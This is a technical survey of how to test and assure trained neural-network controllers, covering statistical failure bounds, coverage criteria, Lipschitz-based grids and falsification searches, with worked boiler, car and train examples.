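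The tester also has to recognise a failure. If the pass/fail check catches only half of the dangerous outcomes, the limit doubles to 6/N. In the boiler tests, this could happen if the check used only the water temperature at the end of each run and so missed brief peaks. The check may miss some kinds of failure every time, and the limit then doesn't cover them.

### Evidence after retraining

The statistical argument applies only to one fixed set of weights. If the controller fails on its 900,000th test and the engineers retrain it, they have a different, untested controller. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini considered it necessary to assume that a repair might introduce a new fault, and saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except a long run without failures. This assumption is even more necessary for a network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

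When a controller's weights change, the hours of testing on a physical rig are lost. Simulated tests are easy to repeat with the new weights, but engineers have to simulate each run again from the start, since the new controller will take the plant through different states. They also have to keep the test cases out of the training data, which is one of Braband and Schäbe's minimum requirements, because a network that has learned the test cases may pass them all and still fail on others. Evidence about other safety measures can also become invalid, because the share of failures that a runtime monitor catches depends on the controller.

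Retraining after every failed campaign until a version passes makes it more likely that an unsafe version passes by luck. Suppose every version has a failure rate slightly above the limit of 3/N. Each then has about a 5 per cent chance of passing N fresh tests. By the 20th version, the chance that at least one has passed is about 64 per cent. If the team plans for 20 versions, it can correct for this by allowing each only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck, which raises the limit to ln(400)/N, or about 6/N. This correction works only if the team counts every attempt.

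### Prior knowledge

Engineers rarely know nothing about a controller before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test results. In the model that Littlewood and Strigini used, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe the observer's belief before the test. With a = 1, b acts like a number of failure-free hours that the observer has already seen. Complete ignorance means b = 0, which gives the even odds described above. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more needs b = 999,000. The engineer therefore has to believe in the million hours almost entirely before the test starts.

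A good record with earlier products doesn't justify a belief this strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

An assessor may also find it hard to justify exact values for a and b. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the controller fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits this statement. In this example, that prior gives an 80 per cent chance that the failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁵ and a 20 per cent chance that it is just above the limit the assessor wants to establish. If that limit is 10⁻³, about 1,600 failure-free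 tests raise the assessor's confidence in it to 95 per cent, compared with 3,000 under the 3/N rule. If the initial confidence is only 50 per cent, the assessor needs almost 3,000 tests, hardly fewer than under the 3/N rule.

The method makes its assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to justify the 80 per cent. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". A strong prior belief is even harder to defend for a network, because its designers can't explain most of its weights.

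### Testing hard conditions more often

Testers can also reduce the number of tests by concentrating on the conditions where failures seem most likely and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose situation x has probability f(x) in service and the tester chooses it with probability q(x). Each observed failure then gets the weight f(x)/q(x), so a failure in a situation chosen ten times as often as it occurs in service counts as a tenth of a failure. Rare-event simulation uses the same correction.

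When there are no failures to weight, the benefit of concentrating tests on hard conditions depends on the assumption that failures can occur only there. Suppose hard conditions make up 1 per cent of service and receive half of 30,000 tests. Ordinary random testing would give a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the assumption holds, the new limit is 1 in 500,000, which is 50 times better. But if failures can also occur in easy conditions, the limit is about 1 in 5,000, which is worse than with random testing because the easy conditions received only about half as many tests. Lin and colleagues found isolated failures in unexpected places, so the assumption is not safe for trained controllers.

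### Sample-based guarantees

Sometimes a tester wants to predict how far the plant will stray, and not just whether it stays within a given limit. Conformal prediction does this with very few assumptions. The tester runs n simulations, records the highest water temperature in each and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. If T_k is the kth lowest, then the peak in the next run satisfies

P(T_next ≤ T_k) ≥ k / (n + 1)

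After 999 runs, the probability that the next run will exceed the highest peak so far is at most 1 in 1,000. This is because each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak if they all come from the same distribution. The bound holds however complicated the network is, since the argument doesn't involve its weights.

The probability in this guarantee covers both the recorded runs and the next one, so it averages over all the sets of 999 runs that the tester might have obtained, including some that are unusually mild. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence in the result for one particular set has to use the weaker bound of 3/999, or about 3 in 1,000.

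The scenario approach, from control theory, gives guarantees of this second kind for designs that engineers have tuned on the same runs. An engineer adjusts d numbers until the requirement holds in all N random runs. If the optimisation problem is convex, which roughly means that it has a single minimum, the probability of a violation in a new run is at most about 3/N for one adjustable number and 16/N for ten, again at 95 per cent confidence. Each further number lets the engineer fit the recorded runs more closely, so success on them is weaker evidence about new runs. Training a network is not a convex problem, and even if it were, a network with a million weights would need well over a million runs for the formula to give a useful limit. The approach is more practical when the weights are frozen and the engineer tunes only a few numbers around the network, such as the limits on its output.

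Both methods require large samples. To show that the probability of a violation is below 10⁻⁷ per run, a tester needs at least ten million runs with conformal prediction and thirty million with the scenario approach.

### Applying the bounds to trained networks

Braband and Schäbe apply the 3/N rule directly to a trained network and consider it workable where a railway can collect data automatically. They expect tests or operating experience to suffice only at low levels such as SIL 1, and ask for an analytical model at higher levels.

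In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues estimate the remaining error probability of a network that detects obstacles in front of a driverless freight train. Their method analyses the network's internal structure, divides the possible images into classes and uses statistical tests across those classes to produce the estimate, with an upper confidence limit. They then combine three modules, each with two channels, and have the system fall back to a safe state unless all three modules agree. For trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, they calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets SIL 3.

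Redundancy makes such a low number possible. If two channels fail independently and each misses one obstacle in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. About 3,000 tests of each channel would support this figure, while testing the pair directly would take three million. But Peleska and colleagues assume that the channels fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini gave a good reason to doubt such assumptions: an input that is difficult for one version tends to be difficult for another. Fog, for example, affects every camera on the train. Using different types of sensor would help, and Peleska and colleagues recommend this to reduce the hazard rate further.

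Their network also only detects obstacles, and conventional control systems decide what the train does. The result is therefore good evidence that statistical bounds can be useful for a trained component, but weaker evidence that they can be useful for a network that controls the plant and so influences its own future inputs.

### When an average is enough

A limit on p applies only to an average over situations, and failures may be concentrated in a few of them. One boiler in 10,000 might have plumbing that keeps the water in a failing range for hours. The average over all boilers could be well below 3/N while that one household is in danger every winter. The average is also of little use if an attacker can choose the inputs, because an attacker who finds a failing input can use it every time.

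Even a very low average failure rate matters when many units are in use. A million boilers that fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would have almost 900 dangerous failures a year. Aircraft makers work with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a similar reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

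An average is enough when the requirement is also an average and is not very demanding. If a separate cut-out protects the boiler, the engineers may only need to show that the network triggers it less than once a year on average. Three boiler-years without a trigger would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred boilers could collect them in 11 days, though those days should preferably be spread across the seasons.

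## Choosing test cases systematically

Random testing can put an upper limit on a controller's average failure rate, but it may leave whole kinds of situation untested. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a short guide to assuring robots and autonomous systems, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario. Testers can gather this evidence using several methods from ordinary software engineering, which start from a list of what the tests must cover. With a learned controller, however, that list may not match the conditions under which its behaviour changes.

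### Equivalence classes and boundary values

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that a program should treat the same way under its specification. The tester divides all possible inputs into such classes and tests at least one input from each. For the one-input boiler controller with the hidden spike, a tester might derive two classes from the specification. If the water is too cold (x below 0), the burner should heat it, and if the water is too hot (x above 0), the burner should turn down. Tests at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 cover both classes. The commands are 0.25 and −0.25, so both tests pass.

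Boundary value analysis adds tests at the edges of each class and just beside them. Programmers often make mistakes there, for example by writing "greater than" where they mean "greater than or equal to". For the boiler, the tester might add −1, −0.999, −0.001, 0, 0.001, 0.999 and 1. The controller passes these tests too, because the spike at 0.301 is well inside a class.

These methods guarantee a test in every class and at every boundary that the specification defines. To conclude anything about the rest of a class, the tester has to assume that the program treats all its members alike. This assumption is often reasonable for hand-written software, because programmers tend to write one branch of code per class. A network has no such branches, and its behaviour changes where its units switch on or off. Training puts those points wherever they reduce the training error. The spiked controller's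 units switch at 0, 0.3005, 0.301 and 0.3015, and only 0 appears in the specification.

Many networks don't have a complete specification from which to draw classes because, as Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, part of it is implicit in the training data. They trained networks of several sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a highway, using 84 inputs. The networks were not supposed to suggest moving quickly to the left when another vehicle was there. A tester would probably treat "vehicle on the left" as a class and run the same tests on every network. But when Cheng and colleagues calculated the highest leftward speed that each of five networks could suggest anywhere in this class, it ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second.

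### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures happen only when several conditions coincide. Suppose an engineer varies ten conditions in a simulation of the boiler, such as outdoor temperature, water pressure and pump speed, and gives each one a low, a middle and a high value. Testing every combination would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. A covering array is a much smaller set of runs in which, for any two conditions, every pair of values occurs at least once. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 runs as the smallest possible size for ten conditions with three values each.

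So few runs are enough because each run covers many pairs of values at once. Ten conditions with three values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 combinations to cover. A single run covers 45 of them. Increasing the number of conditions from five to ten therefore raises the number of runs only from 11 to 14, although the number of full combinations rises from 243 to 59,049.

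An array that covers every combination of t values has strength t. According to *Overview of Covering Arrays*, in the documentation for the statistics program JMP, such an array detects any failure caused by an interaction of up to t factors. This holds only if the failure occurs every time those values coincide. If warm weather and low pressure always make the boiler overheat, it will overheat in at least one of the 14 runs. If it overheats only when the pump is also slow, it may not overheat in any of them, because three conditions have 27 combinations of values and 14 runs can include at most 14.

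With a learned controller, the gaps between the tested values are the larger problem. Pair coverage with v values per condition takes at least v² runs, because any two conditions have that many combinations. Suppose a controller fails only when two of its inputs are each in a window as narrow as the spike's. The tester then needs about 8,600 values per input and at least 74 million tests, whether the controller has two inputs or ten. Covering arrays avoid most of the tests that extra inputs would add, but they can't reduce this minimum.

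Covering arrays are better suited to conditions that naturally have few values, such as whether a window is open or what type of vehicle is ahead. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes Sim-ATAV, a framework that uses them this way. Sim-ATAV tests simulated vehicles with learned components in closed loop, and combines covering arrays with an automatic search for failures.

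### Code coverage and MC/DC

A tester can also measure how much of the program the tests have exercised. The simplest measure is statement coverage, the percentage of program statements that at least one test executes. It is almost useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions.

Avionics developers use a much stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for their most critical code. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program fires the burner if the water is cold and the pressure is normal. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the water condition false, and one with only the pressure condition false. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to test every combination.

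Cheng and colleagues argue that MC/DC is either trivial or almost intractable for neural networks. If the units apply a smooth function such as the arctangent, the program contains no if-statements, so a single test satisfies the criterion. If the units are ReLUs, each contains an if-statement, and the number of combinations of units that are on and off grows exponentially with the number of units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable combinations.

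The argument about ReLUs is too strong if it refers to literal MC/DC. A ReLU acts like an if-statement with a single condition, which only has to be tested as both true and false, so 300 units have 600 outcomes to cover. The number grows exponentially when the tester wants to cover combinations of units, which corresponds to covering every path through an ordinary program. Literal MC/DC is therefore feasible for a ReLU network but very weak, as the spiked controller will show.

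Researchers have tried to find something in between. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes sign-sign coverage, which checks, for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, whether a change of sign in one can independently change the sign of the other. A network with six layers of 50 units has 12,500 such pairs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures MC/DC for networks alongside simpler criteria, and applies it to TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground.

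### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the best known of the simpler criteria. It is the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage. Neuron coverage can show that a large test set leaves part of a network unused. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in the three networks that *DeepXplore* examined.

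Neuron coverage depends on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a small network whose coverage is 67 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75, for the same activations.

Two tests give complete coverage of the spiked controller. At x = −1 all three ReLUs in the spike are off, and at x = 1 all three are on, so every unit has been in both states. This also satisfies MC/DC in the literal sense. The commands are 0.5 and −0.5, so both tests pass.

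These tests never reach the two combinations that produce the spike, in which the first unit is on and the third is still off. But even tests that cover every combination could miss the failure. Tests at x = 0.3006 and x = 0.3014 reach the two missing combinations, and the command is about 0.15 at both points, well below the limit of 1. The failure is between these points, in the middle of the spike.

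A finer criterion, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and requires a test in each. If the training data spanned the whole range of x and k is 1,000, the outputs of all three units on the violating interval fall into their lowest sections. The test at x = −1 already covers those sections, because they include zero. Other variants reward tests that push a neuron's output outside its training range, into what are known in the literature as "corner-case regions". Such outputs are unusual for a single neuron, but the controller's command may still be safe when they occur.

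### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, one early project found preliminary evidence that test sets with higher coverage detect more defects. Another found that most coverage measures rose when testers added adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make the network fail. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the apparent success probably came from searching for adversarial inputs, not from high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

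Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets that activate more neurons, and so have higher coverage, expose more failures. They modified two standard methods for generating adversarial examples to also increase neuron activation, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. Two of these networks compute a steering angle from a camera image, which makes them the closest to controllers. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of tests that made the network fail, only two were both strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 cases.

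The count is slightly biased against the hypothesis, because a positive correlation had to be strong to count as support. Harel-Canada and colleagues also stress that they measured correlation, not causation. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but do not claim that it is useless.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained eight networks on tests that reached different levels of coverage and found that higher coverage did not consistently improve accuracy on adversarial examples. Retraining on coverage-guided tests helped against further tests of the same kind but not against gradient-based attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study, added a larger network and a higher-resolution image dataset, and confirmed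 its main conclusion. Yan and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: when a test reaches a new statement in a program, it usually exercises a new function, but a newly active neuron may only change the output slightly.

Researchers have kept proposing new criteria, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists some from 2024. One of the most ambitious, Neural Coverage (NLC, 2023), measures how widely each layer's outputs vary, without using a threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects that a measure based on variance can fall when the tester adds tests. If a neuron's outputs in two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did.

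The original proposal for NLC was to ignore tests that lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the highest and lowest values differed by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's coverage differs from its ability to reveal faults. A set that consists only of corner cases may find many faults and still have low coverage. They compared an ordinary image test set with a set of slightly perturbed images that NLC's inventors had considered weaker by design. The ordinary set detected 44 of 101 networks with deliberately inserted faults, and the perturbed set detected 46. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria by how well they detect real or inserted faults, and note that the field still lacks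 a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

Researchers still debate neuron coverage, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same criteria to much larger networks. But on the existing evidence, high neuron coverage in testing gives an assessor little reason to trust a controller. Most of that evidence comes from image recognition and adversarial examples, so it is also unclear how coverage relates to dangerous commands in a closed loop. Low coverage may still be a useful sign that the tests have missed some operating conditions.

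### Describing the whole solution space

If researchers could compute a network's "solution space", as Schöning and Pfisterer hope, assessors could use it to define the safety-critical scenarios. Schöning and Pfisterer don't define the term precisely, but it most naturally means the set of all inputs together with the commands the network produces from them.

For the spiked controller, this is easy to compute. The solution space consists of four straight lines that join five points:

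(−1, 0.5), (0.3005, −0.15025), (0.301, 1.3495), (0.3015, −0.15075), (1, −0.5)

An assessor can see immediately that the third point is above the limit and can calculate the safety-critical scenario, which is the interval around that point in which the command is too high. For a network with five inputs and 300 units, the list could have billions of entries.

Schöning and Pfisterer suggest that functional analysis, especially Hilbert space theory, might provide a suitable description. A Hilbert space defines lengths and angles for its elements, which can be whole functions. However, the most common Hilbert space of functions measures the distance between two functions by averaging their squared difference. By this measure, the spiked controller is only about 0.03 away from the harmless line −0.5x, although their commands differ by 1.5 at the tip of the spike. A description for safety assessment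 would have to preserve the largest difference, however narrow the region where it occurs.

They also propose shrinking the solution space by removing unproductive layers, which add parameters without affecting the overall outcome. They call this "already feasible" and cite earlier work, co-written by Schöning, on convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images. Convolutional layers are of little use in a controller that reads a few temperatures, so the method may not transfer. A layer that seems unproductive on typical data could also matter on rare inputs, and engineers would have to assess the reduced network again. A small network is easier to analyse but can still be unsafe, like the spiked controller with its five units.

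The 2023 paper demonstrates neither idea on a controller. Both are research directions, and Schöning and Pfisterer present them as such.

### Turning a grid into a proof

An assessor doesn't need the whole solution space to fill the gaps between tests. A limit on the controller's slope is enough. Suppose that someone has proved that the command never changes by more than L times the change in the input:

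|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y

Suppose also that in every test the controller's command is at least m below the safety limit. Within a distance of m/L from a test, the command can rise by at most L · m/L = m, so it can't exceed the limit. Each test therefore covers an interval of width 2m/L, and a grid of tests spaced no more than 2m/L apart proves the requirement for every input in the range.

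The spiked controller is steepest on the falling side of the spike, where the slope is −3,000.5, so L = 3,000.5. Away from the spike the command is never above 0.5, which suggests a margin of m = 0.5. The spacing is then 1/3,000.5, which divides the range from −1 to 1 into 6,001 cells with a test in the middle of each. The test at x ≈ 0.30095 gives a command of about 1.2, so the tester finds the failure.

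Some test always falls within 0.00017 of the tip and produces a command of at least 0.85. Even if that command had been below 1, it would have been above 0.5, so the tester would have known that the proof was incomplete and that this cell needed more tests. This is why 6,001 tests are enough here, while a tester who relies on hitting the violating interval itself needs about 8,600.

For the plain controller −0.5x, L is only 0.5 and one test is enough. The command is 0 at x = 0, so it can't exceed 0.5 anywhere in the range.

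The tester can calculate a valid L simply by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adding the products. For the spiked controller this gives 12,001, which is four times too high because the calculation ignores the opposite signs of the weights and the order in which the units switch on. The tester would then need 24,002 cells instead of 6,001. In deep networks, such simple limits can be far looser, and finding the true steepest slope requires working out which units can be on together.

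The result also covers only the command. To prove in the same way that the water never overheats, the tester would need a limit on how strongly the whole closed loop reacts to changes in the starting state and disturbances over the entire run.

Each additional input multiplies the number of cells. If a controller has six inputs with the same range and margin, and L limits the change in the command when all six move by the same distance at once, the grid needs 6,001⁶, or about 4.7 × 10²², tests. At a million per second, they would take about 1.5 billion years. A smoother controller needs far fewer tests. If training could keep L down to 5, ten cells per input would be enough, and the million tests would take one second.

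## Searching for failures by optimisation

Testing a controller with many inputs on a dense grid takes too many runs, but a tester can use the result of each run to decide what to try next. Falsification automates this. A program repeatedly simulates the closed loop, changing the starting state and the disturbances to bring the plant closer to violating a requirement, until it finds a violation or reaches its computing limit.

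### Turning a requirement into a number

A pass/fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing, so the search needs a finer measure. Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. "The distance to the car ahead always exceeds 5 m during the first four seconds" becomes

□[0,4] (d > 5)

where d is the distance in metres and the box means "always". The robustness ρ of a run is the margin by which the run satisfies the formula. At each instant the margin is d − 5, and because the requirement has to hold all the time, the smallest margin counts:

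ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5)

Suppose a simulator records the distance once a second in two runs, and the car ahead brakes harder in run B.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: distance (m) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 8 | |
| Run A: margin (m) | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Run B: distance (m) | 20 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 6 | |
| Run B: margin (m) | 15 | 8 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

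Run A satisfies the requirement with 2 m to spare, and run B violates it by 1 m. A negative robustness always means a violation. If run B's robustness had been 0.5 m, it would have passed, but the drop from run A would still have been a reason to explore harder braking.

The robustness of a longer formula is computed from the values of its parts. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time. This can distort the search if the quantities have different scales. If one margin is a distance in metres and another is a steering angle in radians, the angle will almost always be the smaller number, and the distance may never influence the search. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that engineers can rescale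 the variables, but only if they know the range of each one.

### Lowering the robustness

Simulated annealing is one of the simplest search methods. For the two cars, it starts with a random braking pattern for the car ahead, simulates the run and computes the robustness. It then changes the pattern slightly and simulates again. If the robustness falls, the new pattern replaces the old one. If it rises by Δ, the new pattern still replaces the old one with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A change that raises the robustness by 0.5 m has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 0.7 per cent chance at T = 0.1. The search can therefore leave a region where every small change raises the robustness early on, but it rarely accepts a large increase later.

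Evolutionary search keeps a population of patterns, combines parts of the most promising ones and makes random changes. It can handle choices that aren't numerical, such as the type of vehicle ahead, but it is not guaranteed to find the lowest robustness. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, a method for testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It combines evolutionary search with machine-learning models and a method for grouping similar states. STARLA looks for unsafe states instead of low rewards because unsafe behaviour can increase the reward, as when a car arrives sooner by ignoring a stop sign. Zolfagharian compared STARLA with random testing on Cart Pole and Mountain Car and judged it effective at exposing faults within a limited number of simulations.

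Bayesian optimisation is more efficient when each simulation is slow. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, uses the model to predict the robustness of untried patterns and the uncertainty of each prediction, and then simulates a pattern whose robustness might be low. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many inputs or many runs. It also assumes that similar patterns give similar robustness, and Elimelech and colleagues warn that performance can drop sharply when a requirement that combines several conditions breaks this assumption.

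If the tester has equations for both the plant and the controller, the search can calculate which change in the braking pattern lowers the robustness fastest. This is gradient search, and the minimum in the formula causes a difficulty for it. In run A only the distance at three seconds affects the robustness, so the gradient ignores the other four readings. A common remedy is to replace the minimum of the margins m₁, m₂, … with a smooth approximation:

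−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·m₁) + e^(−k·m₂) + …)

For run A this gives 1.59 with k = 1 and almost exactly 2 with k = 10. A small k lets more readings influence the search, but the result can be negative for a safe run, so the program has to check every apparent violation with the true minimum.

### Finding the most likely failure

A search that only minimises robustness may return an improbable failure, such as one where the car ahead stops dead for no reason. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbance at each step. The adversary's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a penalty λ if the run ends without a failure.

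Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total reward. Suppose three moderate brakings in a row, each with probability 0.1, cause a collision. Their total is 3 · ln 0.1 = −6.9. An emergency stop with probability 0.0001, followed by two steps of steady driving with probability 0.8 each, also causes a collision but totals −9.7. The adversary should therefore learn to produce the moderate brakings, which are more useful to an engineer assessing everyday risk.

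The penalty λ must be large enough that a harmless run scores lower than a collision. Three steps of steady driving total only −0.7, so with λ = 5 a harmless run scores −5.7, which is higher than either collision. With λ = 100 it scores −100.7, which gives the adversary a strong incentive to find a collision.

The adversary learns a rule for choosing disturbances rather than one fixed sequence, so the method suits long runs and simulators that have their own randomness. Corso and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning may need many simulations and that its training can be fragile.

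### Estimating how often failures occur

Even the most likely failure may be very unlikely, and an assessor usually needs the total probability of all failures. Rare-event simulation estimates this total by drawing runs from a distribution q in which failures are more common. Each failure gets the weight f(x)/q(x), introduced above for tests of hard conditions, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

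This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For the spiked controller, estimating the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 860,000 uniformly random tests. If the tester draws x only from the range between 0.300 and 0.302 and gives each failure a weight of 1/1,000, about 760 tests are enough, but the tester would have to know where the spike was. The best possible q generates only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, but constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability that the tests are meant to estimate.

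Practical methods work in stages. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of simulations, shifts the sampling distribution q towards the runs with the lowest robustness, and repeats. Multilevel splitting works through a series of thresholds. Suppose failure means that two cars come within 5 m of each other, and the thresholds are 12 m, 9 m, 7 m and 5 m. If one run in ten reaches the first threshold, and one in ten of the runs that reach each threshold continues to the next, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs at each threshold estimate this about as precisely as 280,000 ordinary random runs.

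Both methods can badly underestimate the probability if they miss a group of failures. Suppose multilevel splitting starts with 1,000 random tests of the spiked controller and keeps the 100 with the highest commands, nearly all of which have x below −0.8. There is about a 73 per cent chance that none of them is on the spike. If none is, and later stages make only small changes to the kept tests, the new tests concentrate near x = −1, where the command peaks at 0.5, and the estimated failure probability shrinks towards zero. Corso and colleagues describe combining the weighted estimate with one from ordinary random tests as a partial protection.

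### Corner cases in cruise control and lane keeping

A search can find failures that no controller could have prevented, such as a crash after a slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, therefore looked for situations that were difficult but survivable. They used a simple model of a car to compute a set of states from which some controller could stay safe however the car ahead moved or the road curved. They then started simulations both inside this set and on its edge, where a controller has the least room for error. To choose the disturbances, they treated the car ahead or the curve of the road as the opponent in a game and computed moves that push the controlled car towards unsafe states.

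Chou and colleagues tested several conventional controllers and the open-source driving software of the start-up Comma AI. The lane-keeping results show how much the choice of disturbances matters. Three of the controllers used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the steering a few steps ahead, with horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps. None of the three ever left the lane on a straight road. On roads computed to be difficult, starting from the edge of the safe set, they left the lane in 100, 8 and 1 per cent of runs respectively. Comma AI's original software left the lane in at most 1.4 per cent of runs on a straight road and in every run on the difficult roads. After Chou and colleagues corrected one equation in its vehicle model, it left the lane in below 4 per cent of runs on every kind of road.

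Runs that started on the edge of the safe set, the obvious place to look for failures, didn't always fail most often. When the car ahead braked as hard as the model allowed, one cruise controller got too close in 58 per cent of runs that started inside the set and 42 per cent of those that started on its edge. With a larger gap at the start, the controller first accelerated to its target speed and then reached the slower car too fast.

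Chou and colleagues also ran S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, 100 times on Comma AI's cruise control, with at most 100 simulations each time. It found a violation in 68 searches. In 51 of those, the starting state was in the safe set, so a better controller could have avoided the violation. The other 17 violations might not have been avoidable. None of the controllers was a network trained for the study, most were deliberately left untuned, and the car model was simplified, so the percentages are weak evidence about real cars. The method needs no knowledge of the controller's internals, so engineers could apply it to a network if they can compute the safe set.

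### Replacing the network with a cheap copy

With a learned controller, running the network can take most of the search time. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured this for a simulated car whose network reads its heading η and its distance d from the centre line. In 50 searches, the network accounted for 79 per cent of the computing time. Their tool, Synthify, replaces it during the search with a formula that has only three constants:

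steering = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

Synthify first adjusts the constants until the formula steers much like the network. It then uses simulated annealing to find a run in which the formula violates the requirement, and repeats that run with the real network. If the network violates the requirement too, Synthify reports a failure. If not, it adjusts the constants so that the formula matches the network better on that run, then continues the search.

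Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on eight simulated systems. They ran 50 searches with each tool on each system and repeated the whole experiment ten times. In a separate test, each tool had ten minutes to find as many violations as it could.

| System | Successful searches, PSY-TaLiRo (%) | Successful searches, Synthify (%) | Violations in ten minutes, PSY-TaLiRo | Violations in ten minutes, Synthify |
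|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 561.1 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 100 | 0 | 23.9 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0 | 100 | 82.4 | 177.1 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2 | 100 | 59.9 | 150.9 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 100 | 0 | 159.3 |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0 | 100 | 5.7 | 626.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0 | 100 | 0 | 472.0 |
| Oscillator | 99.0 | 100 | 90.1 | 470.7 |

The formulas were fairly crude copies, and their outputs differed from the network's by 19 per cent of the output range on average. But they raised Synthify's success rate as well as saving time. Without them, the rate fell to 51.7 per cent for the same number of searches, perhaps because the robustness changes more smoothly under a linear controller.

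Synthify also found more kinds of failure. Most of the requirements combined several limits, and a search can keep violating the easiest one without violating the others. Synthify targets one limit at a time, choosing at random in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise choosing the limit that earlier runs came closest to violating. On average it found violations of 84 per cent of the limits, compared with 35 per cent for PSY-TaLiRo.

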